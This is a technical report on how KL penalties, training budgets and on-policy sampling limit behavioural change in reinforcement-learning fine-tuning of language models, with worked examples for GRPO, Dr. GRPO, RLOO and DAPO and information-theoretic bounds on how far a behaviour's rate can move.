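# How KL regularisation limits behavioural change in small reinforcement-learning fine-tuning runs

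## Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, the reference model and the training budget

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning takes place after a language model has learned to write text from a large corpus. The model answers a set of prompts, a reward function scores the answers, and an update to the weights makes the better-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from a check such as comparing a final answer with the known one. Developers often add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty grows as the model's distribution over answers moves away from that of a frozen copy, usually the model as it was before this stage. When a small run changes a model little, the penalty may be partly responsible, but so may the small number of updates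 and the fact that the run learns only from text the model already produces.

### Policies, behaviours and updates

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treats the model as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The prompt is the situation and the response is the action.

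Here, a behaviour is a property that a response either has or lacks, such as refusing the request or ending in the correct answer. Its rate is the total probability of all responses with that property, averaged over the prompts of interest, and its base rate is the rate before training. Training changes the model's weights, which shifts the probabilities of many responses at once, so a behaviour's rate can change even if the reward doesn't depend on that behaviour.

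The update itself is short to write. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the general form of a policy gradient as a score multiplied by a direction:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ stands for the weights, and the gradient is the direction in which to move them so that the sampled response y becomes more probable. The factor A is the advantage, the amount by which y scored better than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the model solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts. With the average reward as baseline, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. (Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, computes its baseline from several responses to the same prompt.)

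### The objective with a KL penalty

With the penalty included, training looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the first term is the expected reward over the policy's own responses and π_ref is the reference model. According to *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025), the reference is usually the model that supervised fine-tuning produced, and training starts from that same model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given responses. The penalty coefficient β is a price: in the account of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), it fixes how much reward can justify a departure of a given size. Since it is a price in units of reward, a value of β means little until one knows the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalised theirs to mean 0 and variance 1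 on the original model's samples.

The KL penalty is usually added because a learned reward model has errors, which a policy that maximises its score alone may exploit (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Ziegler and colleagues also gave this reason, and added that the penalty keeps the policy's outputs varied. Their third reason was that the penalty was part of their style tasks, since human raters judged only the style of a continuation and the KL term had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

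The idea is older than large language models. KL control, a branch of optimal control theory, studies agents that maximise reward while staying close to a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues applied it to recurrent networks trained on melodies and molecule strings, using a fixed copy of the trained network as the prior. Ziegler and colleagues later applied the method to GPT-2. They found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so in some experiments they used a controller that adjusted β to reach a target divergence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that human ratings were best at KL coefficients of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. The penalty has since become less common. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert names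 GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the 2026 recipes that omit it.

### KL divergence in numbers

The KL divergence of π from π_ref is the average of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over responses y drawn from π. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Take one prompt, and look only at whether the response is a refusal. The reference model refuses with probability 0.10 and the trained policy with probability 0.30. Then

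KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.30 · ln(0.30 / 0.10) + 0.70 · ln(0.70 / 0.90) = 0.330 − 0.176 = 0.154 nats

The divergence over full responses is at least this large, because the wording may also have changed. If each refusal earned a reward of 1, the expected reward would have risen by 0.20. At β = 0.04, the KL penalty would have subtracted only 0.006, too little to restrain the change much.

This is the reverse direction, which averages over the trained policy's samples. The forward direction averages over the reference model's samples, and here it comes to 0.10 · ln(0.10 / 0.30) + 0.90 · ln(0.90 / 0.70) = 0.116 nats. The two differ much more when the behaviour is rare in the reference model. If the reference model had refused only once in a thousand responses, the same final rate of 0.30 would give a reverse divergence of 1.46 nats and a forward one of 0.35. Lambert notes that the reverse direction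 is large when the new model puts substantial probability where the reference model put little. Training uses the reverse direction because the available samples come from the policy.

A KL figure is also ambiguous unless it specifies whether it applies to a whole response or to a single token. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Sequence-level KL divergence is the average of that sum across responses, while per-token KL divergence divides it by the number of tokens. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 8 nats for 24-token continuations, or a third of a nat per token. Over a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem, the same 8 nats would be 0.008 nats per token. A per-token figure of 0.05 nats looks small but amounts to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens.

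### The old policy is a different model

Generating responses is slow, so many methods sample a large batch and then make several updates on it. The policy that generated the batch is called the old policy. After the first update, the current policy no longer matches the old one, so the algorithm corrects for the mismatch by weighting each token by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old policy. Clipping removes the gain from pushing this ratio outside a set range, 1 − ε to 1 + ε.

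Clipping slows the policy's movement away from the old policy, which itself changes during training, while the KL penalty discourages distance from the fixed reference model. With ε = 0.2, if a favoured token had probability 0.10 when the model sampled the batch, raising it above 0.12 brings no further gain. The next batch starts from the new probability, so after ten batches this threshold could rise to 0.62.

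The training loop in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, keeps two copies of the policy. An outer loop copies the current policy into the reference model, and an inner loop copies it into the old policy before every new batch. In the reported run, the policy received one update per batch, so the probability ratio between the current and old policies was still 1 at that update and clipping had no effect. Any restraint in the objective had to come from the KL penalty, which had a coefficient of β = 0.04.

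The reference model can also change during training. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for 10,400 steps with β = 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore pulled the policy towards a model at most 400 steps old and could not hold the policy near its starting point. A low KL divergence on the training chart would not show how far the policy had moved since training began.

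Notation adds to the confusion. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) measures the divergence from the pre-trained model, which this report calls the reference model, and gives that model the subscript "old".

### What makes a run small

The budget of a run has five parts. The table gives them for two well-documented runs, neither of them small.

| Part of the budget | What it governs | DeepSeekMath-RL 7B | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
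|---|---|---|---|
| Update steps | how often the weights change | one per sampled batch | 10,400 |
| Prompts | how varied the training situations are | about 144,000 questions | 32 per step, 1.6 passes over the data |
| Samples per prompt | how many responses the algorithm can compare | 64 | 16 |
| Learning rate | how far one update moves the weights | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| Trainable parameters | which weights can move at all | a 7-billion-parameter model | DeepSeek-V3-Base |

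"Small" may refer to any row. For example, a run can train on a single prompt for thousands of steps or make one pass over many thousands of prompts. The last stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, used about 10,000 prompts, and Lambert calls it a small-scale run. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, can reduce the value in the fifth row without changing the others.

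More training steps can partly make up for a lower learning rate, and vice versa. Adam, the most common optimiser for this kind of training, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so a rough limit for a hundred steps at 0.000001 is 0.0001. The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero gives about 0.03, roughly 300 times higher. Neither run would reach its limit unless every update moved the weight in the same direction, and a given change in the weights can have a large or small effect on behaviour. Still, two runs with the same β but such different limits are not comparable tests of a KL penalty.

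### Three candidate limits on change

The KL penalty is the first candidate explanation for limited behavioural change, but there is reason to doubt it for short runs. At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so the KL term exerts no pull. Close to the reference model, the divergence grows with roughly the square of the change. In the refusal example, a rise from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 0.0005 nats of divergence. A rise from 0.10 to 0.30 is 20 times larger and adds nearly 300 times as much. A run that ends early may never move far enough from the reference model for the penalty, at an ordinary β, to matter much relative to the reward.

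Over longer runs the penalty can matter. Lambert reports that in TMax, a recipe for models that work in a computer terminal, a small KL term made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe sets β to 0. He also shows a run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with no penalty, in which the KL divergence rose at first and then fluctuated over about a million sampled responses. This is only one run, but evidently a model trained without the penalty does not always keep moving further from its starting point.

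The training budget is the second factor that could be limiting how much the policy changes. If it is, the behaviour should still be changing when training stops, and more steps or a higher learning rate should change it further.

The third is on-policy sampling, which means that the model trains on responses drawn from the current policy. An update acts directly only on these sampled responses. If a behaviour has a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and each step uses 512 responses, the batch size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, about one step in twenty will contain an example. The other nineteen give no direct push towards the behaviour, however large its reward would have been. Lambert describes the resulting resistance to change as implicit regularisation, which is present even when β is zero, because each update acts on outputs to which the model already gives some probability. SFT lacks this restriction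 because its examples can be arbitrarily far from anything the model would write.

Experiments can partly separate the candidate explanations. Setting β to zero and changing nothing else tests the effect of the penalty, and extending the run at a fixed β tests the effect of the budget. For on-policy sampling, the natural comparison is with SFT on responses from another source, continued until both models do equally well on the task. This comparison is harder to control because ordinary SFT also lacks the negative advantages that lower the probability of bad answers.

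## DeepSeekMath: advantages from groups of sampled answers

*DeepSeekMath*, a paper from DeepSeek-AI, Tsinghua University and Peking University, introduced GRPO as a modification of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO needs a second large network to compute advantages. GRPO instead computes them by comparing the scores of several answers to the same question, so the reward can change the policy only through questions whose answers receive different scores.

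### Replacing the value model

In PPO, the baseline for each token comes from a value model, a network that predicts the remaining reward from that point in the response. It is typically about as large as the policy, and developers have to train both at once. It is also hard to train well, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token, while the value model needs an accurate prediction at every token. GRPO instead uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt as the baseline. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) reports that this roughly halves the memory and computation that training needs.

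GRPO also applies the KL penalty in a different place from PPO. PPO usually subtracts β · log(π / π_ref) from the reward at each token, so the penalty becomes part of the advantage, and divergence later in the response can lower an earlier token's advantage. GRPO instead subtracts a KL term from the training objective. This term acts on each token according to that token's own probabilities, and the advantages depend only on the scores.

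### The steps of an update

For each batch of prompts, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Copy the current policy to the old policy, and sample G responses per prompt from it.
2. Score the responses, which gives r₁ to r_G for each prompt.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation: A_i = (r_i − mean) / std.
4. Give every token of response i the advantage A_i.
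5. For each token, compute w, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old policy. Take the smaller of w · A_i and clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i.
6. Subtract β times the k3 estimate of the KL divergence, ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current policy's.
7. Average over the tokens of each response and then over the G responses, and move the weights so that the result increases.

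As a single formula, the objective for one prompt is

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t [ min( w · A_i, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ) − β (ρ − log ρ − 1) ]

where |o_i| is the number of tokens in response i, and w and ρ differ from token to token.

The minimum in step 5 makes clipping one-sided. If the advantage is positive, only the upper limit applies. When w has fallen below 1 − ε, the minimum selects the unclipped product, so the gradient can still raise the token's probability. If the advantage is negative, only the lower limit applies, and the gradient can still reduce the token's probability when w is above 1 + ε.

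Clipping can matter when a run makes several updates on one batch, or when it refreshes the sampling copy only every few updates. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues, 2025) tested refreshing the copy less often and found that this performed as well as GRPO with fresh samples, or better.

Step 4 is crude because it gives a useless detour in a correct solution the same positive advantage as the step that solved the problem. DeepSeekMath also reports tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which scoring each reasoning step separately worked better than scoring whole answers.

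### Two correct answers out of eight

Suppose the policy answers a problem eight times and gets two answers right, with each correct answer scoring 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 · 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Software that divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The advantages in a group always sum to zero. Here the two correct answers total +3.46 and the six wrong ones total −3.46.

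The rarer result gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the seven wrong answers gets −0.38. If seven are correct, the one wrong answer gets −2.65.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the reward. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that scores correct answers 1 and incorrect answers −1. If two of eight answers are correct, the rewards have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.866, so the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58.

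In the general objective, the KL coefficient β is measured in units of reward. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so its β is measured in units of that standard deviation. In the example, β = 0.04 is equivalent to 0.04 × 0.433 = 0.017 in the original 0-or-1 reward. The standard deviation of such a reward is at most 0.5, so a given β restrains the policy at most half as much in GRPO as it would without the division. It restrains the policy least on prompts where the answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

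### Groups with identical scores

If all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, every score equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Implementations therefore need a small constant in the denominator, which Mroueh and colleagues add to the variance under the square root. Every advantage is then zero, so the reward part of the update vanishes for that prompt. The KL term remains, so once the policy has moved away from the reference model, the update for that prompt only moves it back towards the reference.

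A learned reward model rarely gives exact ties, but small differences between its scores can produce large advantages. If four answers score 0.70 and the other four score 0.71, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four were wrong and four were correct. The update is then just as large, even though the 0.01 difference may be noise in the reward model.

With a verifiable reward, all the answers in a group often score the same. For a prompt that the policy solves with probability p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the number of answers in the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies this formula to Big-Math, using success rates for 215,608 problems from 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B. In groups of eight, 44% of prompts would give no reward gradient, and in groups of 64, 17% would. A small run that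 samples eight answers per prompt could therefore get no reward gradient from nearly half its samples.

Those success rates are for one fixed model, and they change during training. Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, with one adjustable parameter per prompt. As the simulated policy learned to solve the prompts, the share of groups in which every answer got the same score rose towards one. Training can therefore slow down as the model improves, even without a KL penalty.

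The choice of reward affects how often ties occur. Jayadas and colleagues trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using groups of five answers, β = 0.001 and up to about 312 steps. They compared a reward for exact matches with two versions that gave partial credit for overlapping words, which gives different scores to more of the answers in a group. By step 180, the exact-match reward had produced the lowest accuracy with each of three random seeds, even when accuracy was measured by exact matches. The nine runs differed only in reward and seed, so the ranking is fairly secure for this model. Ties plausibly explain the ranking, although partial credit also changes which answers the training favours.

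### What the samples can reach

If a rewarded behaviour has a base rate of 1%, a group of eight sampled answers has about an 8% chance (1 − 0.99⁸) of containing at least one success. For a group of 64, the chance is about 47%.

If exactly one answer in a group of G succeeds, its advantage is √(G − 1), which is 2.65 in a group of eight and 7.94 in a group of 64. Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare success and give it more weight, but they take more compute to sample. If all prompts have the same base rate, sampling eight answers to each of eight prompts gives the same 47% chance of at least one success as sampling 64 answers to one prompt.

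Near these extremes, a large step is also riskier. Mroueh and colleagues derived a lower bound on how much an update increases the reward. The bound subtracts a penalty for moving away from the old policy, and this penalty contains the factor (1 − σ)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. The factor is 1 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 9 when it succeeds 1% of the time. The actual increase may be far from the bound, but the bound is a reason to keep steps small on very hard prompts.

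For 11.2% of the Big-Math prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's 64 attempts were either all right or all wrong. Some of these prompts would eventually give a group with both right and wrong answers, because a problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts. Bay and Yearick therefore go too far in treating all of them as out of reach at any group size.

A low starting rate also doesn't rule out a large change. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a variant of GRPO with β = 0 to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had received extra pretraining on mathematics. The GRPO training raised the model's success rate on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 0.6% to 50%. At 0.6%, about one in twenty groups of eight answers contains a success, so a batch of 128 prompts would have about six such groups. That may be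 enough to start with, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, and a success on one can raise the success rate on others.

However, the 0.6% probably understates the model's ability. The test used one answer per problem, with the most probable token chosen at every step, and the prompt format may have hidden some ability. Another model in the study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved none of the MATH500 problems with the same prompt template but 69% with no template. In such a case, reinforcement learning may mostly restore an ability that a different prompt would have revealed without any training.

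### The weight of the KL term

Whether the penalty can limit a short run depends on how its gradient compares with that of the reward. Only the policy's probability in ρ = π_ref / π depends on the weights, so ∇ρ = −ρ ∇log π and ∇log ρ = −∇log π. The gradient of the k3 estimate is therefore

∇(ρ − log ρ − 1) = (1 − ρ) ∇log π

With one update per batch, clipping drops out, and each token's contribution to the update, before averaging, is

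[ A − β(1 − ρ) ] ∇log π

An appendix to *DeepSeekMath* gives the same expression with the signs arranged differently. The advantage and the KL weight multiply the same direction, so they are directly comparable. On average, the KL part is the gradient of the forward divergence rather than the reverse, although the two are nearly equal close to the reference model.

At the first update, ρ is 1 and the KL weight is zero. If training then raises a token's log-probability by 0.1, making the token about 10% more probable, ρ falls to e^(−0.1) = 0.905. At β = 0.04, the KL weight is 0.04 × (1 − 0.905) = 0.0038. A correct answer in the earlier example has an advantage of 1.73, about 450 times as large.

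For a token that has become more probable, ρ lies between 0 and 1, so the weight cannot exceed β, however far the token's probability rises. For a token that has become less probable, ρ has no upper limit. If the token's probability has fallen to a twentieth of the reference model's, the KL term pushes it up with a weight of 0.04 × 19 = 0.76, but the policy samples that token only a twentieth as often as the reference model would.

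Comparing single tokens makes the penalty look weaker than it is where right and wrong answers contain the same text. Positive and negative advantages cancel there, while the KL contributions for a given token all have the same sign and add up. For example, if all eight answers are equally long and begin with the same sentence, the reward contributes 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 = 0 to each token of that sentence, apart from rounding. The penalty can therefore limit changes that earn no reward well before it can limit changes that do. It has almost no effect on a rewarded behaviour in the first updates of a run at β = 0.04, but this can change later as the groups become more uniform and the reward gradient shrinks.

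### The DeepSeekMath run

DeepSeekMath applied GRPO to DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, a model that had already been through SFT on worked solutions. The run used about 144,000 questions from that SFT data, related to the benchmarks GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). For each question, the policy generated 64 answers of up to 1,024 tokens. The rewards came from a learned reward model rather than a verifiable 0-or-1 check. The learning rate was 0.000001 and β was 0.04, with one update per batch.

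Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark not covered by the training questions. These gains are moderate in percentage points, but the gain on GSM8K removed nearly a third of the errors.

It is hard to tell what limited the gains, because the description of the run omits the number of updates and the final KL divergence, and there is no matching run with β = 0. The batch size of 1,024 is also ambiguous. If it counts answers, each batch held 16 questions and one pass over the data took about 9,000 updates. If it counts questions, one pass took about 140 updates.

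Two other measurements are more informative about on-policy sampling. The researchers drew many answers per question from the model before and after GRPO. Training improved the accuracy of the most common answer among K samples (Maj@K), but not the proportion of questions with at least one correct answer among K samples (Pass@K). GRPO had apparently made correct answers more frequent without enabling the model to solve new questions. DeepSeekMath suggests that the cause might be plain sampling on questions from the SFT stage. The KL penalty could also have contributed, because it was applied throughout training.

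DeepSeekMath separately compares two ways of fine-tuning the 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers only, one using answers from the initial model and the other using answers from the current policy. The two did about equally well early in training, but the second did better later. The paper's explanation is that the current policy's answers at first differ little from the initial model's. A short run may end before they differ much.

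DeepSeekMath also reports a second round of GRPO, in which the latest policy became the new reference model. Accuracy improved further, but the researchers also updated the reward model with new samples, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of changing the reference model.

### Dr. GRPO, leave-one-out baselines and DAPO

Several later methods change how GRPO turns scores into updates. Bay and Yearick give a simple way to compare them when rewards are 0 or 1. It uses the average of ∇log π(y | x) over the correct answers in a group minus the average over the wrong answers. The reward part of a GRPO update for that prompt is this difference multiplied by σ, the standard deviation of the group's scores. If k of the G answers are correct, σ = √(k(G − k)) / G. In the example with two correct answers out of eight, the correct answers have a total weight of 2 × 1.73 / 8 = 0.43 and the wrong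 answers have 6 × 0.58 / 8 = 0.43, both equal to σ. The result holds for the first update on a batch and leaves out the KL penalty and the division by response length.

Liu and colleagues used a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") in the Llama run. It removes two divisions from GRPO, including the one by the standard deviation. Without that division, the advantages in the example are +0.75 and −0.25, and the update is multiplied by σ² instead of σ.

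Liu and colleagues objected to this division because it gives more weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes GRPO as loudest on prompts that are almost decided, such as a group split 7–1. This is true of the single odd answer, whose advantage is ±2.65, but not of the prompt as a whole. A 7–1 group has a multiplier of 0.331 in GRPO, against 0.5 for an even split. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the multipliers are 0.109 and 0.25, so dividing narrows the relative gap but does not reverse it.

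Dr. GRPO also replaces the division by response length with division by a constant, such as the maximum response length. In GRPO, a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 has a weight of −0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long, and only a tenth of that if it is 1,000 tokens long. GRPO therefore penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with a 0-or-1 reward and no KL penalty. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this, and wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter. Growing response length in a GRPO run may therefore come partly from the division by length.

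REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers in its group, so the baseline does not depend on the answer's own score. With two correct answers out of eight, a correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = 0.857 and a wrong one has 0 − 2/7 = −0.286. These are the Dr. GRPO advantages multiplied by 8/7. Liu and colleagues and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, both show that the factor is always G / (G − 1) for a group of G answers. At G = 64 it is only 1.016.

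DAPO keeps the division by the standard deviation but changes which groups enter the batch. It keeps sampling until the batch contains only prompts with at least one correct and one wrong answer. A given mixed group has the same multiplier as in GRPO, but the average over the batch is larger because no groups with zero advantage dilute it. If 44% of the groups would have had identical scores, replacing them with similar mixed groups makes the average about 1.8 times as large.

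| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | RLOO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | replaced |
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 0.109 | 0.125 | 0.331 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 0.188 | 0.214 | 0.433 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.286 | 0.500 |

Multiplying every advantage by the same factor changes Adam's steps very little, because Adam rescales the gradient by its recent size. These multipliers therefore mainly change the relative weight of different prompts and, if β is above zero, the weight of the reward against the KL term. At the same β, the KL penalty has more weight relative to the reward in Dr. GRPO than in GRPO, because the reward gradient is smaller and the KL gradient is not. For a group with two correct answers, that relative weight is 2.3 times as large.

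In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the hardest quarter of prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO after 150 steps. Part of this gap may reflect GRPO's larger steps, since σ is greater than σ² for every mixed group. DAPO was the fastest of the three but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The simulation had no shared weights, so progress on one prompt could not help with another.

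*DAPO* also tests its sampling rule on a real model, Qwen2.5-32B, using the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Plain GRPO reached 30% accuracy. Several other changes raised this to 42%, and adding the sampling rule raised it to 50%. The other changes included pooling all the tokens of a group so that each counts equally, and raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. The system also had no KL penalty. Because the researchers added the changes one after another, the eight-point gain is the sampling rule's effect on top of the rest, and the rule might contribute less or more alone. The rule also makes step counts harder to compare, since a DAPO run may sample far more answers than a GRPO run with the same number of updates.

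## How much a behaviour can change: the case of a yes-or-no reward

Comparing the reward gradient with the KL gradient shows what limits the next update. Two other calculations help show how far a behaviour can change over a whole run. The first uses the KL divergence measured after training to put a ceiling on the change in any behaviour. The second uses β to find how often a behaviour would occur if training continued to its optimum. For small runs, the two results can differ greatly.

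### From a measured divergence to a rate

Let p be a behaviour's rate in the reference model, q its rate in the trained policy, and D the sequence-level reverse KL divergence between the two models. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, discarding information about the responses can never increase the divergence. Reducing each response to a yes or a no discards almost everything about it, so

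q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D

The left-hand side, written kl(q, p), is the divergence between the two yes-or-no distributions. The chain rule for KL divergence, which *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) lists alongside the inequality, splits D into kl(q, p), plus q times the divergence among responses that have the behaviour, plus 1 − q times the divergence among responses that lack it. The last two terms come from changes in wording and content that don't change the yes or no. Neither can be negative, so dropping them gives the inequality.

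No simple formula gives the highest possible q for a given p and D, but a computer can find it almost instantly by trial and error.

| Base rate | Highest rate at D = 0.01 | at D = 0.1 | at D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 22% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 8% | 36% |
| 10% | 14% | 26% | 69% |
| 50% | 57% | 72% | 100% |

A divergence of 0.01 nats limits a common behaviour to a change of a few percentage points, but it allows a behaviour at 0.1% to become eight times as frequent. Small per-token divergences can produce the total in the last column because they add up over a response, as *Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves. At 0.001 nats per token, a 1,000-token response reaches D = 1, which is enough for a behaviour to go from 1% to 36%.

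The limits for falling rates follow by symmetry from those for rising rates. If a model refuses a class of harmful requests 99% of the time, D = 0.1 allows the refusal rate to drop to 92%, which means eight times as many failures. Removing a rare behaviour takes very little KL divergence, with a drop from 1% to zero requiring only −ln(0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats.

All these figures are upper limits, which a policy reaches only if all of its divergence comes from shifting probability from one kind of response to the other, with no change within either kind. Real training also changes phrasing, length and format, which all count towards D. A large D is therefore only weak evidence that a behaviour has changed much, though a small D is good evidence that it hasn't.

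### Pinsker's inequality and tighter bounds

A simpler bound follows from the shape of kl(q, p). With p fixed, both its value and its slope are zero at q = p, and its second derivative is 1/(q(1 − q)). Since q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, the second derivative is at least 4 everywhere, so kl(q, p) is at least 2(q − p)². Combining this with the data-processing inequality gives Pinsker's inequality:

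|q − p| ≤ √(D/2)

Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact at a base rate of 50%. For D = 0.1 it allows a rise of 22.4 points, to 72.4%, where the two-outcome calculation gives 72.0%. At a base rate of 1% it allows the same rise, to 23.4%, although the true limit is 8%. It is loose there because its proof uses only the fact that the second derivative of the KL divergence is at least 4, and at 1% the second derivative is about 100. From D = 2 upwards the inequality rules nothing out, because the permitted change reaches 100 points. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 8 nats is well above this. At 8 nats, even the two-outcome limit would allow a behaviour with a base rate of 0.03% to become certain.

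The two-outcome limit is the tightest possible using D alone, but the two models contain much more information than that single number. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) replaces D with a curve that gives the highest attainable rate for each base rate. Its clearest example is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. Whatever the reward, a behaviour with base rate p has a rate of at most 1 − (1 − p)^N under this method. For N = 10, the KL divergence is at most 1.40 nats. If the base rate is 1%, the curve gives a limit of 9.6%, while Pinsker's inequality gives 85%.

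Kulynych and Asoodeh report that for N = 10 their bound is 83 percentage points tighter at the extremes and 14 points tighter in the worst case. Part of this advantage arises because they compare it with Pinsker's inequality, which is weakest near 0 and 1. For the same 1.40 nats and a 1% base rate, the two-outcome limit is 45%, which closes about half of the gap between Pinsker's bound and theirs.

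Estimating the curve for a pair of models requires samples from the reference model only. The method computes the ratio of each response's probabilities under the two models, then adds up the ratios from highest to lowest. Kulynych and Asoodeh tried this on the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complies with harmful requests, using responses of up to 512 tokens. In some tests they changed only the software that served the model, and in others they compressed its weights. When only the software changed, the limits on one benchmark stayed within 5 points of the original rate. The limits for compressed weights were loose. The same method would apply to a policy before and after training, but its error guarantee grows with the largest possible ratio, which can be enormous for long responses.

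### Which prompts and outputs the limit covers

The bounds depend on the measured divergence D and the prompts used to measure it, not on the coefficient β. A run with β = 0 that ends at D = 0.01 has the same guarantee as a run with β = 1 that ends at the same D.

If D is an average over a set of prompts, the limit applies to the behaviour's average rate over those prompts. *Lost and Found in Translation* (2026) proves a result of this form for a different kind of model by applying the data-processing inequality to each input and then using the convexity of kl(q, p) to extend the result to the average. The proof does not cover other inputs, so a divergence measured on mathematics questions during training does not limit how much the model's answers to harmful requests may have changed.

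The average divergence can also be small when behaviour changes a lot on a few prompts. Suppose the divergence is 1 nat on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest. The average is then 0.01 nats, but a behaviour could go from 1% to 36% on the affected prompts. More generally, if the average divergence is D, the divergence on a fraction w of the prompts can be as high as D/w.

Counting only part of the response sometimes gives a tighter limit. If the first 20 tokens determine whether the response is a refusal, only the divergence in those tokens matters. At 0.001 nats per token, D is 0.02 for those tokens, so a behaviour that starts at 1% can rise to at most 3.6%, compared with 36% when all 1,000 tokens are counted. This calculation requires per-token figures for the opening tokens, because their divergence may be much higher than the average over the whole response.

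The bound holds only if the model samples its responses the same way as when D was measured. Many evaluations instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and training swaps these probabilities, the divergence is only 0.0008 nats, but greedy decoding switches from always choosing the first token to always choosing the second.

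### The optimum for a given coefficient

The calculation from β starts with a single prompt and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Among all policies with success rate q, the closest to the reference model is the one that keeps the relative probabilities of the successful responses as they were, and does the same for the failures. Its divergence is exactly kl(q, p). Training with the plain objective therefore amounts to maximising q − β · kl(q, p). The derivative of kl(q, p) with respect to q is the change in log-odds, so at the optimum

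ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/β

In other words, optimal training multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). For whole responses the same result reads

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

which is called the exponentially tilted policy. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, derive the success rate from this formula and point out that, for a fixed β, it depends only on the base rate.

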